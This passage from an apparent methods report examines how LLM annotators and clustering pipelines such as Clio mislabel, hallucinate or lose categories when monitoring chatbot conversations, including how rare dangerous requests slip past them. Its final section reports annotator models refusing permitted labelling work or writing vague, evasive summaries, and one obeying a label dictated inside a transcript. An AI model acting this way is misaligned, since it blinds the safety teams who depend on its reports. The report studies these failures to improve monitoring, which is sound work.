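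OpenAI's definition of Expressing excludes any message that asks for something, so these messages do not qualify. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and used a separate category, Other, for everything else. Their definition is closer to the word's ordinary meaning, but it lets the categories overlap. The Nigerian user was both sharing an upsetting experience and asking for advice, so two labels fit and the model had to pick one.

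The method of combining labels probably made this worse. The model labelled each user message separately, with the five previous turns as context, and the conversation received the most frequent label. Suppose the Nigerian user had written three messages saying that he had paid the seller, that the seller had gone silent and that he felt foolish, and then a fourth asking how to get his money back. The first three could count as Expressing and only the last as Asking, so the conversation would be labelled Expressing, even though a person who read the whole conversation would say that he wanted advice.

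The same problem affects the trend. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared 449 users' first three active months with their last three and found that the Expressing share had risen by 13.7 percentage points. Since they followed the same people, newcomers can't explain the increase. But the rise may largely mean that people now give more background before they ask a question. The researchers recognize this mixture of disclosure and request and consider it the distinctive feature of chatbot use. A reader who saw only a rising line marked "Expressing" would probably conclude instead that people were increasingly turning to chatbots to share feelings.

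These changes also make it risky to compare the figures with OpenAI's, where Expressing made up 11% of messages over roughly a year. The two studies use the same model and category names, but they differ in the definition, the unit and the amount of context. Any of these differences, or a difference in the users, could explain the gap between 11% and a fifth.

### Uses that a category list hides

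Correct labels can still give an analyst little information. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used OpenAI's topic prompt and got results much like OpenAI's own: 28.8% Practical Guidance, 22.0% Seeking Information, 21.5% Writing and 8.5% Technical Help. An analyst might conclude from these figures that people in the four countries studied use ChatGPT much as people elsewhere do.

The researchers then derived topics from the conversations themselves. They embedded the first ten turns of each conversation, grouped the embeddings into 500 small clusters per country, and merged these into 36 to 53 topics. One model drafted the topic names, a model from another company checked them, and the researchers reviewed the result. This made the differences between countries much easier to see. Health and wellness was the largest topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), while in Pakistan it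 was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%). Current affairs came second in Nigeria (7.0%), and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan.

OpenAI's scheme hides these uses in different ways. Health is one of the 24 categories, but it also covers eyebrows, skincare and fitness routines, and the published groupings fold it into Practical Guidance. Someone worried about bad medical advice would need to separate questions about symptoms from those about eyebrows, and even the detailed list can't do that. Translation has its own category, inside Writing, but the label doesn't record which languages people translate between.

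The list has no category for religion. The prompt's examples put "Is turkey bacon halal?" under cooking and "Summarize the Book of Matthew" under arguments and summaries. Even if the model follows these instructions perfectly, its labels will not show religious use. No accuracy score would reveal this, because the reference labels come from the same list.

Open-ended discovery also misses topics, because a topic has to be common enough, and distinct enough in its wording, to form a cluster. Religion did not appear among Brazil's 15 largest topics, yet one of the Brazilian conversations the researchers describe began with a verse of scripture and turned to the user's difficulty in preparing for a religious role. Clustering presumably put conversations like that under health or self-reflection.

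A study can also hide uses by excluding some conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while Anthropic had reported that programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Much of that gap probably reflects different users, but Anthropic's figure also left out conversations that had no possible connection to a job, which raised programming's share.

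### Rewording the prompt and running it again

Early models were very sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo whether 234 German website texts were news. He wrote ten versions of the instructions, tried each at a low and a high temperature, and repeated everything ten times. Agreement between pairs of versions averaged 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, below the 0.8 that researchers usually want. Two versions differed only in whether they used the word "classify" or "rate", and agreement between them never exceeded 0.6.

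Repeating the same instructions was less of a problem. At the low temperature (0.25), agreement between runs was above 0.9. At the high temperature (1), it reached 0.85 only when Reiss took the majority answer from five runs.

Newer models give fairly consistent labels when run again, though not perfectly consistent ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), labels from the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4 Pro agreed with those from its earlier runs at a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made little difference. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends temperatures between 0 and 0.3 for labelling, which is reasonable but evidently doesn't guarantee identical labels.

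The set-up of a labelling task affects the labels more than chance variation between runs does. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same and changed only how the task was arranged. The designs asked about the two labels together or separately and showed one tweet or six at a time, and half also asked the model how confident it was. There were 12 designs, all reasonable, and each model ran every design three times.

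Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. For the same tweets, the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. Showing six tweets at once lowered the estimated share of offensive language by 5.9 percentage points on average. For hate speech, the same change raised the share in three models and lowered it in four, so a standard correction would not work for every model.

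Ordinary margins of error leave out nearly all of this variation. For offensive language, sampling 3,000 tweets gives a margin of about 1.5 points either way. Adding the variation between runs barely changes it, but adding the variation between designs widens it to about 11 points. The models' stated confidence was little help in finding unreliable labels, and asking for it changed the labels. People are also sensitive to how a task is arranged, but on comparable versions the models' estimates varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech.

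People disagree about what counts as hate speech, so these figures are probably worse than they would be for a topic such as cooking. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels, especially in tasks that require interpretation, and that taking a majority vote only partly solves the problem. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that, for most of their models, small changes to the prompt altered the label more often on texts that human readers disagreed about. In a monitoring pipeline, labels for "is this Python code?" should therefore be fairly reliable, while labels for "is this user in distress?" could depend heavily on the question's wording.

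### Errors that affect some users more than others

Random errors in individual labels mostly average out over a large sample, which is why rerunning the classifier hardly changed the percentages in Reiter and colleagues' study. Systematic errors shift the percentages in one direction, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. If these errors affect everyone equally, the overall percentages will be wrong, but comparisons between groups may still be sound. But if they depend on a user's language, topic or style, the classifier can make groups look different when they aren't.

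Suppose that 10% of messages from each of two groups are hostile, and that a classifier catches 80% of those in both. It wrongly flags 3% of the harmless messages in group A but 8% in group B. The measured shares are then:

group A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 10.7%

group B: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 15.2%

Group B looks over 40% more hostile, and labelling another million messages would only make the false difference look more certain.

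A model with a high overall score can still produce labels that lead to wrong conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often a model's labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion across 37 labelling tasks. On several tasks, models had F1 scores above 0.93 and their labels still led to a wrong conclusion more than half the time. A few errors in the same direction are enough to hide or reverse a small real difference between two groups.

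*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each conversation completed the user's main task, and by its labels, frequent users completed more tasks. But the label did poorly when two people checked it on a sample of WildChat conversations. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one person and 0.12 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.25.

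Many of the conversations the model labelled incomplete had no real task, such as those where the user said only "Hi", so the label partly measured how concrete a request was. Frequent users may well get more done, but they may also just state their requests more concretely, and this label can't separate the two. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this and treat completion as a stand-in for concreteness.

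Reliability can also differ between two labels that an analyst wants to compare. In an older test on WildChat, Shi, Wang and colleagues (*WildFeedback*, 2024) had GPT-4o look for signs that users were satisfied or dissatisfied. Its kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. A company that tracked the ratio of happy to unhappy users this way would measure dissatisfaction less reliably than satisfaction.

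Evidence is mixed on whether models label conversations less reliably in languages other than English. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's labels for parts of clinical conversations with human labels. Agreement was 0.846 in English, 0.813 in Hindi and 0.804 in Telugu. The gap is small and, with ten conversations per language, could be due to chance. The study tested a recent model on three widely spoken languages, so it is weak evidence about rarer languages or people who mix two languages in one sentence.

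The four-country study doesn't resolve this either, because the researcher read Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation, so the reference labels also missed any meaning lost in translation. Language and intent are also correlated. In India, 88.6% of conversations labelled Doing were in English, compared with only 68.7% of those labelled Expressing. Expressing, the least reliable label, is therefore more common when people write in other languages. Most of that difference comes from the topics people discuss, but an analyst who compared Expressing rates between English and Hindi speakers would still be relying on the classifier's least reliable label.

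Dialect has a much larger measured effect, though in invented texts. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote pairs of short texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). He asked 19 models, including the gpt-5-mini that OpenAI used, yes-or-no questions about each text. Every model was more likely to call the AAVE version angry, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 of the 19 were more likely to call it toxic, by 9 points on average. The models were also 77 points less likely to call its tone professional.

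These numbers can't be applied directly to chatbot traffic, because Törnberg wrote the texts to contain many features of the dialect and asked about tone, not topic. But a safety team that counts angry or abusive messages is asking almost the same question. The work label could also be affected, because gpt-5-mini already seems to treat a professional style as a sign of work. Switching to another model would probably not help, since nearly all the models tested were biased in the same direction. A team can test its own classifier much as Törnberg did, by rewriting a few hundred messages in another dialect or language and counting how many labels change.

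## How grouping and naming can produce categories that are not there

Clustering can reveal uses that a fixed list of categories misses, such as the religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. But it produces groups whether or not the conversations form distinct ones, and a model then writes a title for every group, so sensible titles are weak evidence that the categories exist.

### Why k-means always finds groups

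An analyst who runs k-means has to choose k, the number of clusters, in advance. Suppose twelve summaries lie at equal distances along a line, from 1 (entirely about recipes) to 12 (entirely about losing weight). There are no groups here, only a gradual change. With k = 3 and starting centres at 1, 4 and 11, the algorithm goes through these rounds:

| Round | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | New centres |
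|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–7 | 8–12 | 1.5, 5, 10 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 2, 5.5, 10 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 2, 5.5, 10 |

The third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. A model could plausibly title the three clusters "find recipes", "plan healthy meals" and "lose weight". With starting centres at 2, 7 and 10, the algorithm produces the clusters 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 instead, which puts summaries 3 and 4 together although the earlier run separated them.

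Both runs try to make the same total as small as possible:

J = sum, over all points, of (distance from the point to its cluster's centre)²

J is 17 in the first run and 15 in the second, which is why programs usually try several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest J. But a low J isn't evidence of real groups, because adding clusters also lowers it. With k = 12, every summary is its own centre and J is zero. K-means always divides the summaries into k parts, even when there are no groups.

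Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran k-means on simulated data, each set with 2,000 points and six variables. They chose k by the silhouette score, which is near 1 when clusters are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. They then repeated the clustering from different random starts and compared the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), a measure of agreement between two groupings that is 1 when they are identical and about 0 at chance level. Three of the sets contained no groups at all:

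| Simulated data | Clusters chosen | Silhouette | ARI between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 10 | about 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Round, bell-shaped cloud | 7 | about 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Stretched cloud (correlated variables) | 2 | about 0.26 | 1.00 |

The silhouette score was about 0.82 on data that contained five real groups. A chart of each cluster's average values appeared to show distinct types even for the random points, and only the low agreement between runs revealed the problem. The stretched cloud is more worrying because k-means cut it in half the same way every time, which shows that a perfectly repeatable category can still be an arbitrary slice of a continuum.

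Clio represents summaries in 768 dimensions rather than six, so these exact scores don't apply to it. Clusters can still be useful, just as a county is a convenient way to refer to part of a continuous landscape, but it is a mistake to treat their borders as discoveries about users.

The same data can also support several reasonable groupings. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, clustered models' solutions to maths problems by their wording and by the models' internal activity. A single topic dominated 82% of the clusters based on wording, compared with 37% of those based on internal activity. Clio's groupings similarly depend on the facet question, because summaries of what a conversation is about will group differently from summaries of how the user writes prompts.

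### How a model names a group

In its naming prompt, Anthropic describes the 50 sampled summaries as "a group of related statements" and asks the model for a name that fits most of them and distinguishes them from nearby groups. The prompt includes no option to answer that the summaries have nothing in common, so when that is the case, the model must either find a theme or write something vague.

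A random sample of 50 summaries is large enough to identify a cluster's main theme. If 70% of the cluster shares a theme, about 35 of the 50 summaries will contain it, and the number will rarely fall below 29. But the sample can miss rare themes. A theme that makes up 2% of the cluster has a 36% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.98⁵⁰). Even if it does appear, the cluster's name will probably leave it out, because the model has been told to name what most of the summaries share.

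Some pipelines show the model the most central members of a cluster instead of random ones. The resulting titles are probably crisper, but they describe the middle of the cluster and may not fit conversations near its edge. Asking the model to contrast a cluster with neighbouring ones may lead it to emphasize a feature that sets the cluster apart but belongs to only some of its members. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that titles can overemphasize certain topics.

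A model can also write convincing titles without reading anything. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked GPT-4 to list the topics in a collection of US congressional bills without showing it any of them. Over 95% of its topics were in the collection's official list. When they repeated the test with science fiction summaries that another model had invented, none of its topics matched. A model could easily guess titles such as "debug code" and "draft professional emails" for any chatbot's conversations, so their plausibility is weak evidence that they fit the clusters they name.

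### Four faults in a category

Analysts sometimes pass titles on without checking them. Li and colleagues had 120 people answer questions about the bills or the stories using various topic tools, and 13% of those who used TopicGPT copied its topic descriptions word for word.

The worst fault is a hallucinated category, a theme that the data do not contain. TopicGPT has a model propose topics directly from the documents instead of using k-means. It produced the topic "agriculture" for a collection of maths problems. Li and colleagues attribute errors like this to the method's sensitivity to its prompt, which includes fixed examples.

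More often, a title fits some members of a cluster and not others. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) grouped real chatbot dialogues by their opening question and had GPT-4o name the 21 clusters. One was "Cooking, Recipes & Dangerous Content", with false statements in 17.65% of its dialogues. A safety team can't tell from that figure whether the false statements were about cooking or dangerous content, though readers can at least see from the title that the cluster is mixed. In one of Anthropic's WildChat examples, a user asked why their crew in a Roblox game wanted ranked matches only when the top crews were online. Clio placed this under "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies", although the user had asked nothing about business.

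A title can also be true of every member but too broad to be useful. At the top level, Clio grouped the WildChat request for philosophical concepts with a question about graphics-card use while training a language model. Their shared title, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", would fit most chatbot requests. TopicGPT similarly produced a single main topic for the 2,000 science fiction summaries, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. Checks that test only whether a title is accurate will pass titles like these.

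The remaining fault is that one behaviour can be split across several clusters, which can't be detected by examining any one of them. Each cluster can have an accurate title while none shows how common the behaviour is. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 conversations ask for an essay to hand in as the user's own work, and k-means divides them by subject into six clusters of 500. In a list ordered by size, all six would rank below a cluster of 1,000 conversations about CVs. The hierarchy should reunite them, but only if the model gives all six the same parent.

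In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated ChatGPT histories, the largest health cluster in Brazil held 9.2% of conversations, but health came to 17.3% when they grouped clusters into broad themes by keywords in the cluster titles. Tamkin and colleagues warn that several Clio clusters may describe the same behaviour. In their comparison of languages, a cluster with an unusually high share of Japanese conversations could therefore have a near-duplicate with a different mix of languages.

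Reading a cluster's members won't show whether conversations are missing from it. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) grouped factual claims written by language models. Its clusters scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, but it also reports a "missing rate" of 13.8% for claims that the method left ungrouped when they belonged in a cluster.

### Clio's categories for invented conversations

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written to fit 20 known topics. In one version of the test, Clio created every level of the hierarchy without access to the original topics. Tamkin and colleagues judged the result by inspection and reported no accuracy score for it.

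Most of the categories were sensible. Clio put most software questions under expert guidance on software development and most health questions under personalized health and fitness advice. But it put a large share of the geopolitics questions in a cluster titled "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct, but say the cluster doesn't have a single meaning.

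Clio also created a category for analysing "complex global issues in politics, culture, and society" and put much of the original topic on books and literary analysis there. It grouped many of the geopolitics questions with technology problems. An analyst who wanted to know how many people discussed international politics would probably look in the first category, count some conversations about novels, and miss many of the geopolitics questions.

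The hierarchy's rule that each small cluster must go under exactly one parent probably contributed to this. If some geopolitics clusters landed beside technical ones, the step that rewrites parent titles would produce a title broad enough to cover both. The new title would describe the parent accurately, but it would hide the poor assignment that made it necessary.

In a second set of invented conversations, on concerning topics, Clio also split requests for help with academic cheating across several clusters. The largest share went to a cluster about cheating and avoiding detection, and the next largest to one about conducting unethical research or falsifying results. Both are reasonable places to look, but the size of the first cluster alone would understate how much cheating there was.

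### How a dozen conversations disappear

Suppose 12 conversations in a run of 100,000 involve the same unusual and dangerous request. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assume that a run of this size has 1,000 small clusters with about 100 members each. The 12 conversations could end up in several places:

| Where the 12 conversations go | Share of the cluster | Expected number among the 50 summaries used for naming |
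|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100 | 12% | 6 |
| Three clusters of 100, four in each | 4% | 2 |
| One unusually large cluster of 5,000 | 0.24% | 0.12 |
| A cluster of their own | 100% | all 12 |

In the first two cases, the model will probably see the dangerous requests, but it has to write a title that fits most of the sample, so it will name the other subject. In the third, there is an 89% chance that it sees none of them. Only in the last case does the behaviour get its own title, and in a research run a minimum cluster size of 25, say, would then delete it. (Anthropic doesn't publish its thresholds.)

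Creating that separate cluster would also do little to lower J. Suppose the 12 conversations are at a distance of 1 from the centre of their current cluster. Giving them their own centre would lower J by roughly 12 (12 × 1²). Using that centre to split a cluster of 1,000 ordinary conversations would lower J by 20 (1,000 × 0.02) if it reduced their average squared distance from 0.40 to 0.38. K-means therefore tends to use extra clusters to divide common behaviours, unless the rare conversations are very far from everything else.

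The concern score doesn't necessarily help someone find the 12 conversations. If each of them scores 5 and the other 88 in their cluster score 1, the cluster averages 1.48. To stay readable, Anthropic's chart comparing concern scores with its safety classifiers leaves out clusters that average below 1.75, which would include this one.

Screening before clustering works better. If an analyst first keeps only the conversations that score 4 or 5, and there are 400 of those, the dozen make up 3% of the data instead of 0.012% and are much more likely to form their own cluster. This depends on the annotator having scored them correctly. Safety runs also drop the size thresholds, which removes one of the two ways to lose a small group. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

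The same caution applies to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's broad themes, in which religion appears only for Nigeria and Pakistan. A country has no share for religion if none of its cluster titles mentions religion, even if many of its users ask about it.

### Testing whether a category is real

Anthropic's staff rated nearly all of Clio's titles accurate, but they could see each title next to its members, and a broad title easily passes that kind of check. In a harder, blind test, a person or a model gets the full list of titles and one conversation that played no part in the naming, and has to choose the title it belongs under. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) ran this kind of test on 64 clusters of training texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had named. The model chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Many of the errors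 may have been confusions between similar clusters.

Matching items back to named clusters gets harder as the number of clusters grows. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, grouped the short self-descriptions on Twitter profiles into 2 to 50 clusters, then had Gemini Pro name the clusters and assign profiles back to the names. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of clusters rose, and in their statistical model, 20 extra clusters cut the odds of a correct assignment by about 40%. They also filled clusters at random for comparison. On a measure that corrects for chance, the real clusters did barely better than the random ones at the highest counts. A few outliers may have inflated the random result, and Twitter profiles are much shorter than conversations. Still, their preferred range was 16 to 22 clusters, and Clio can produce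 thousands. A fairer version of the test for Clio might offer only the 20 titles nearest to the conversation.

A tester can also check a group by hiding its title from reviewers. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025), reviewers read some of a group's documents, worked out a category, and applied it to other documents. If their category picks out the rest of the group, the group's documents have something in common, whatever title the model gave them. The best models did this about as well as a human reviewer, with no statistically detectable difference, so a company could use them to run the test on thousands of groups.

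An even simpler test is to show a reader five conversations from one cluster and one intruder from another, and ask which is the intruder. Guessing would be right one time in six, so 20 correct answers in 100 attempts is little better than chance, while 90 is evidence that the cluster has a real theme. The intruder should come from a neighbouring cluster, because a request for a poem among tax questions would be too easy to spot.

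An analyst can test whether a category depends on arbitrary choices by rerunning the pipeline with different random starting positions, numbers of clusters and samples of summaries for naming. If a category about caring for elderly parents appears in nine runs out of ten with a similar share each time, it is probably not an accident of one run. If it appears in only three, the analyst should not publish its percentage. A category can pass this test without having natural borders, as the stretched cloud in Pinto and colleagues' simulations shows.

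The most direct way to check for hallucinated categories is to assign conversations to clusters at random, run the naming step, and count how many clusters still get a specific, confident title. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (Miller and Alexander, 2024), 39 people and ChatGPT named both real and random clusters, and could answer "None" if no name fitted. The random clusters are a necessary comparison because people readily see patterns in small samples of noise.

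Recent models can avoid inventing a category if the instructions let them answer that there is none. Goudarzi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 sets of five maths solutions and asked whether at least four shared a specific approach. The models could answer that there was no coherent category, and generic labels such as "algebraic manipulation" didn't count.

| Judge | Real clusters judged coherent | Random sets judged coherent |
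|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 185 of 225 (82%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 174 of 225 (77%) | 9 of 80 (11%) |

Even with strict rules, the models found a theme in up to one random set in nine. The result for real clusters also looks somewhat better than it should, because the test used the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre, which are weak evidence about its edges. But the low rates for random sets suggest that adding a "no common theme" option to a naming prompt like Clio's would be an easy improvement.

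In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the draft titles and flagged clusters that were too mixed to name. The pipeline then moved conversations from those clusters to other topics if they were similar enough, and left the rest out. Between 5% and 9% of each country's conversations ended up with no topic, which is more accurate than forcing them into one. But these conversations were typically very short, off-topic, full of code or in several languages, so people who mix languages are probably underrepresented in the topic figures.

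### How accurate model-written topics are

Tamkin and colleagues name LLooM and TnT-LLM, both from 2024, among the systems closest to Clio. LLooM uses a model to pull out key sentences, clusters them, and has the model write a concept for each cluster. Li and colleagues tested LLooM on the congressional bills, which people had already sorted by subject. They measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common official subject in their group. LLooM scored 0.23, TopicGPT scored 0.52, and LDA scored 0.70. LDA is a much older method that groups documents by the words they share and describes each topic with a list of keywords.

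People still found the model-written topics easier to understand than keywords. Li and colleagues describe LLooM's topics as reasonable and appealing despite the low score, and suggest that its repeated summarizing loses information. To one participant, LLooM's topic "Environmental Efforts" looked like the right place to find policies on water pollution, but it also contained a document about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. A topic can therefore have a readable title and still be badly sorted, although LLooM's scores are a poor guide to what a pipeline could achieve in 2026 because it depends on older models.

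Tests on synthetic data can greatly overstate how well a method groups text. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) had models sort the errors of text-generation systems into types and describe each type, then compared the groups with reference groups using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. With one method, GPT-4o's groups had an ARI of 0.73 on synthetic data but only 0.14 on real data. K-means fell from 0.44 to 0.05. GPT-4o's descriptions of the groups also matched the reference descriptions less well on real data, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.70 on synthetic data. Part of the drop may be because real errors can be sorted in many defensible ways, whereas synthetic errors are created to fit set types. Real conversations are ambiguous in the same way, so a pipeline that recovers synthetic topics well may still do much worse on real traffic.

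## When the annotator refuses or softens harmful content

An annotator model may decline to label or summarize conversations that contain threats, sexual content, accounts of self-harm or requests for help with weapons. These are often the conversations a safety team most wants to find, so even a low overall refusal rate can remove a large share of them from the team's counts.

### Why a model declines to describe something

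Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests. A model annotating a harmful conversation receives such a request word for word in the transcript, along with an instruction to describe it. The model may refuse the request instead of following the instruction. That refusal protects nobody, because a sentence saying that a user asked how to make a nerve agent doesn't help anyone make one.

A detailed enough summary of a bomb recipe is itself a bomb recipe, so describing harmful content can amount to assisting with it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, argue that a model should stop when it meets harmful material, even if the task is only to translate or summarize it. They compare the model to a professional translator, whose code of ethics requires refusing such work. This rule is defensible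 for a public chatbot, but an annotator needs to keep working when it meets harmful material. A developer that followed the advice would make its models worse at monitoring unless it also taught them to recognize when they are being used as monitors.

### What the program receives

An annotator can fail to describe a conversation in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others:

| What happens | What the program receives | Where it can end up |
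|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A polite sentence declining the task | Among the summaries, as if it described the conversation |
| Empty or malformed answer | Nothing, or text with no valid label | Discarded as a technical fault |
| Block by the provider's filter | An error code, or a reply marked as a refusal | Discarded, or stored as a blank |
| Evasion | A valid but vague summary, such as "discuss a sensitive topic" | Counted as an ordinary conversation |
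| Answering or obeying the conversation | A reply to the user, or a label that the user dictated | Counted under whatever label it resembles |

An annotator's open refusals can create a misleading category. Refusals are worded similarly, so their embeddings will probably be close together and k-means may put them in one cluster. A naming model could then title the cluster "decline inappropriate requests", and an analyst would think the observed model had refused its users.

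Filter blocks are easy to overlook because they may not look like errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, explains that several current Claude models have separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. The program that sent the request then gets a normal response with a field that marks it as a refusal. Elsewhere, Anthropic's documentation lists refusals that the model writes as ordinary text and error codes for invalid input. A program that checks for only one of these three will miss the others.

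Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to grade other models' answers to test questions in Portuguese. Claude refused to score any model's answer to two of the six safety questions. The program computed the averages from the other four questions without any warning, and the same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier sets of results.

The last row of the table covers a different failure, in which the annotator acts on requests in the transcript instead of just describing them. It may write a poem that a user asks for at the end of the transcript, or follow a user's instruction to label the conversation harmless. Anthropic writes the start of the summary for the model, which makes it less likely to reply to the user or refuse openly. But the model can still finish the sentence vaguely, which replaces an open refusal with an evasive summary.

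### How often annotators refuse

Refusal rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the model and the task. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, asked nine models to label hate speech in 1,178 posts that combined an image with text. GPT-5 refused to label 261 of them (22%). The other eight models, including the smaller GPT-5-mini, each refused at most 0.7%.

In an earlier test, *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 memes. When sent the refused images without their text, the model refused half of them again, so the image alone was enough to trigger those refusals. The text had presumably triggered the rest. One refused meme was a harmless joke about India since independence. The paper's breakdown of correct and incorrect labels is supposed to exclude refusals, but it adds up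 to all 487 memes, so it is unclear how the refusals were counted.

A model's refusal rate can vary widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none of Sun and colleagues' posts. But according to Lantern's summary of Lipphardt's *Dual Standards* (2026), the model blocked every attempt to use it to judge how heavily other chatbots had moderated their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the same task without refusing. Teams therefore need to measure refusals on their own prompts and data rather than rely on a low rate from another study.

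Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, had two small Llama models list the themes in research interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, even though the prompts gave them the role of an anthropologist analysing interviews. The stated reason was often that the descriptions of violence were too graphic. Passages with a racial slur almost always led to a refusal, although the speakers weren't using it as an insult. The models also refused some requests at the later step of naming clusters.

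These are small models from 2024, so a current pipeline should do much better. The more lasting lesson is that the researchers' quality scores didn't reveal the problem, even though up to 65% of the interview was missing for some of the men. Runs with many refusals scored about as well as runs with few, because the scores measured only the themes that the models had produced.

There is less evidence on self-harm and extremism, where most studies measure whether a model answers a user rather than whether it will label a conversation. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, warns that safety training can make models less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data. Refusal doesn't seem to have seriously impaired Clio. Anthropic's reviewers rated its summaries of flagged conversations well, although it was less accurate on invented conversations about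 concerning topics.

### What dropping refusals does to a percentage

Suppose that 2% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the annotator refuses 30% of those and 0.5% of the rest. To isolate the effect of refusals, suppose also that every label it does give is correct:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 600 | 490 | 1,090 |
| Labelled | 1,400 | 97,510 | 98,910 |
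| All conversations | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

If the analyst drops the refusals, the measured share is 1,400 / 98,910, or about 1.4%, and nearly a third of the harmful conversations have disappeared. In general, with a true share p and refusal rates a for harmful conversations and b for the others:

measured share = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

When a and b are equal, the measured share is p, so dropping refusals doesn't bias it. But annotators refuse harmful content more often than harmless content. In this example, 600 of the 1,090 refused conversations are harmful, or 55%, compared with 2% of all conversations.

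An analyst who knows only how many conversations the annotator refused can still calculate limits for the true share. It is lowest if every refused conversation is harmless and highest if every one is harmful:

lowest: 1,400 / 100,000 = 1.4%

highest: (1,400 + 1,090) / 100,000 = 2.49%, or about 2.5%

The true figure of 2% lies between the two limits. The gap between them always equals the overall refusal rate, which is 1.09 percentage points here. In this example, the true share could be nearly 80% higher than the lower limit. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the gap, because the number of refusals would grow in proportion.

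The refusal rate on harmless conversations matters a lot here because there are so many of them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found refusal rates of 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 on material based on Wikipedia articles. If the annotator in the example refused 2% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%, the upper limit would rise to about 4%.

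In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5 refused 152 of the 462 posts whose correct label was hateful (33%, close to the 30% in the example) and 109 of the 716 harmless ones (15%). As a result, hateful posts made up only 34% of the posts that GPT-5 answered, compared with 39% of the whole collection.

Dropping refusals can also distort comparisons between groups. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models that answered questions instead of labelling conversations. In one test, a Llama model refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Studies of bias often remove refusals before scoring, which also removes this difference. Putting the refusals back didn't help, because the scoring tools that could distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a refusal as unbiased. This made the group that the model refused more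 often look better treated. A monitoring pipeline has the same problem if it counts refusals as "not harmful".

### Softened descriptions

The limits of 1.4% and 2.5% don't cover evasion, because a vague summary counts as an answer. If the annotator describes a request for a threatening letter as "help writing a letter", the output doesn't show that the threat was left out.

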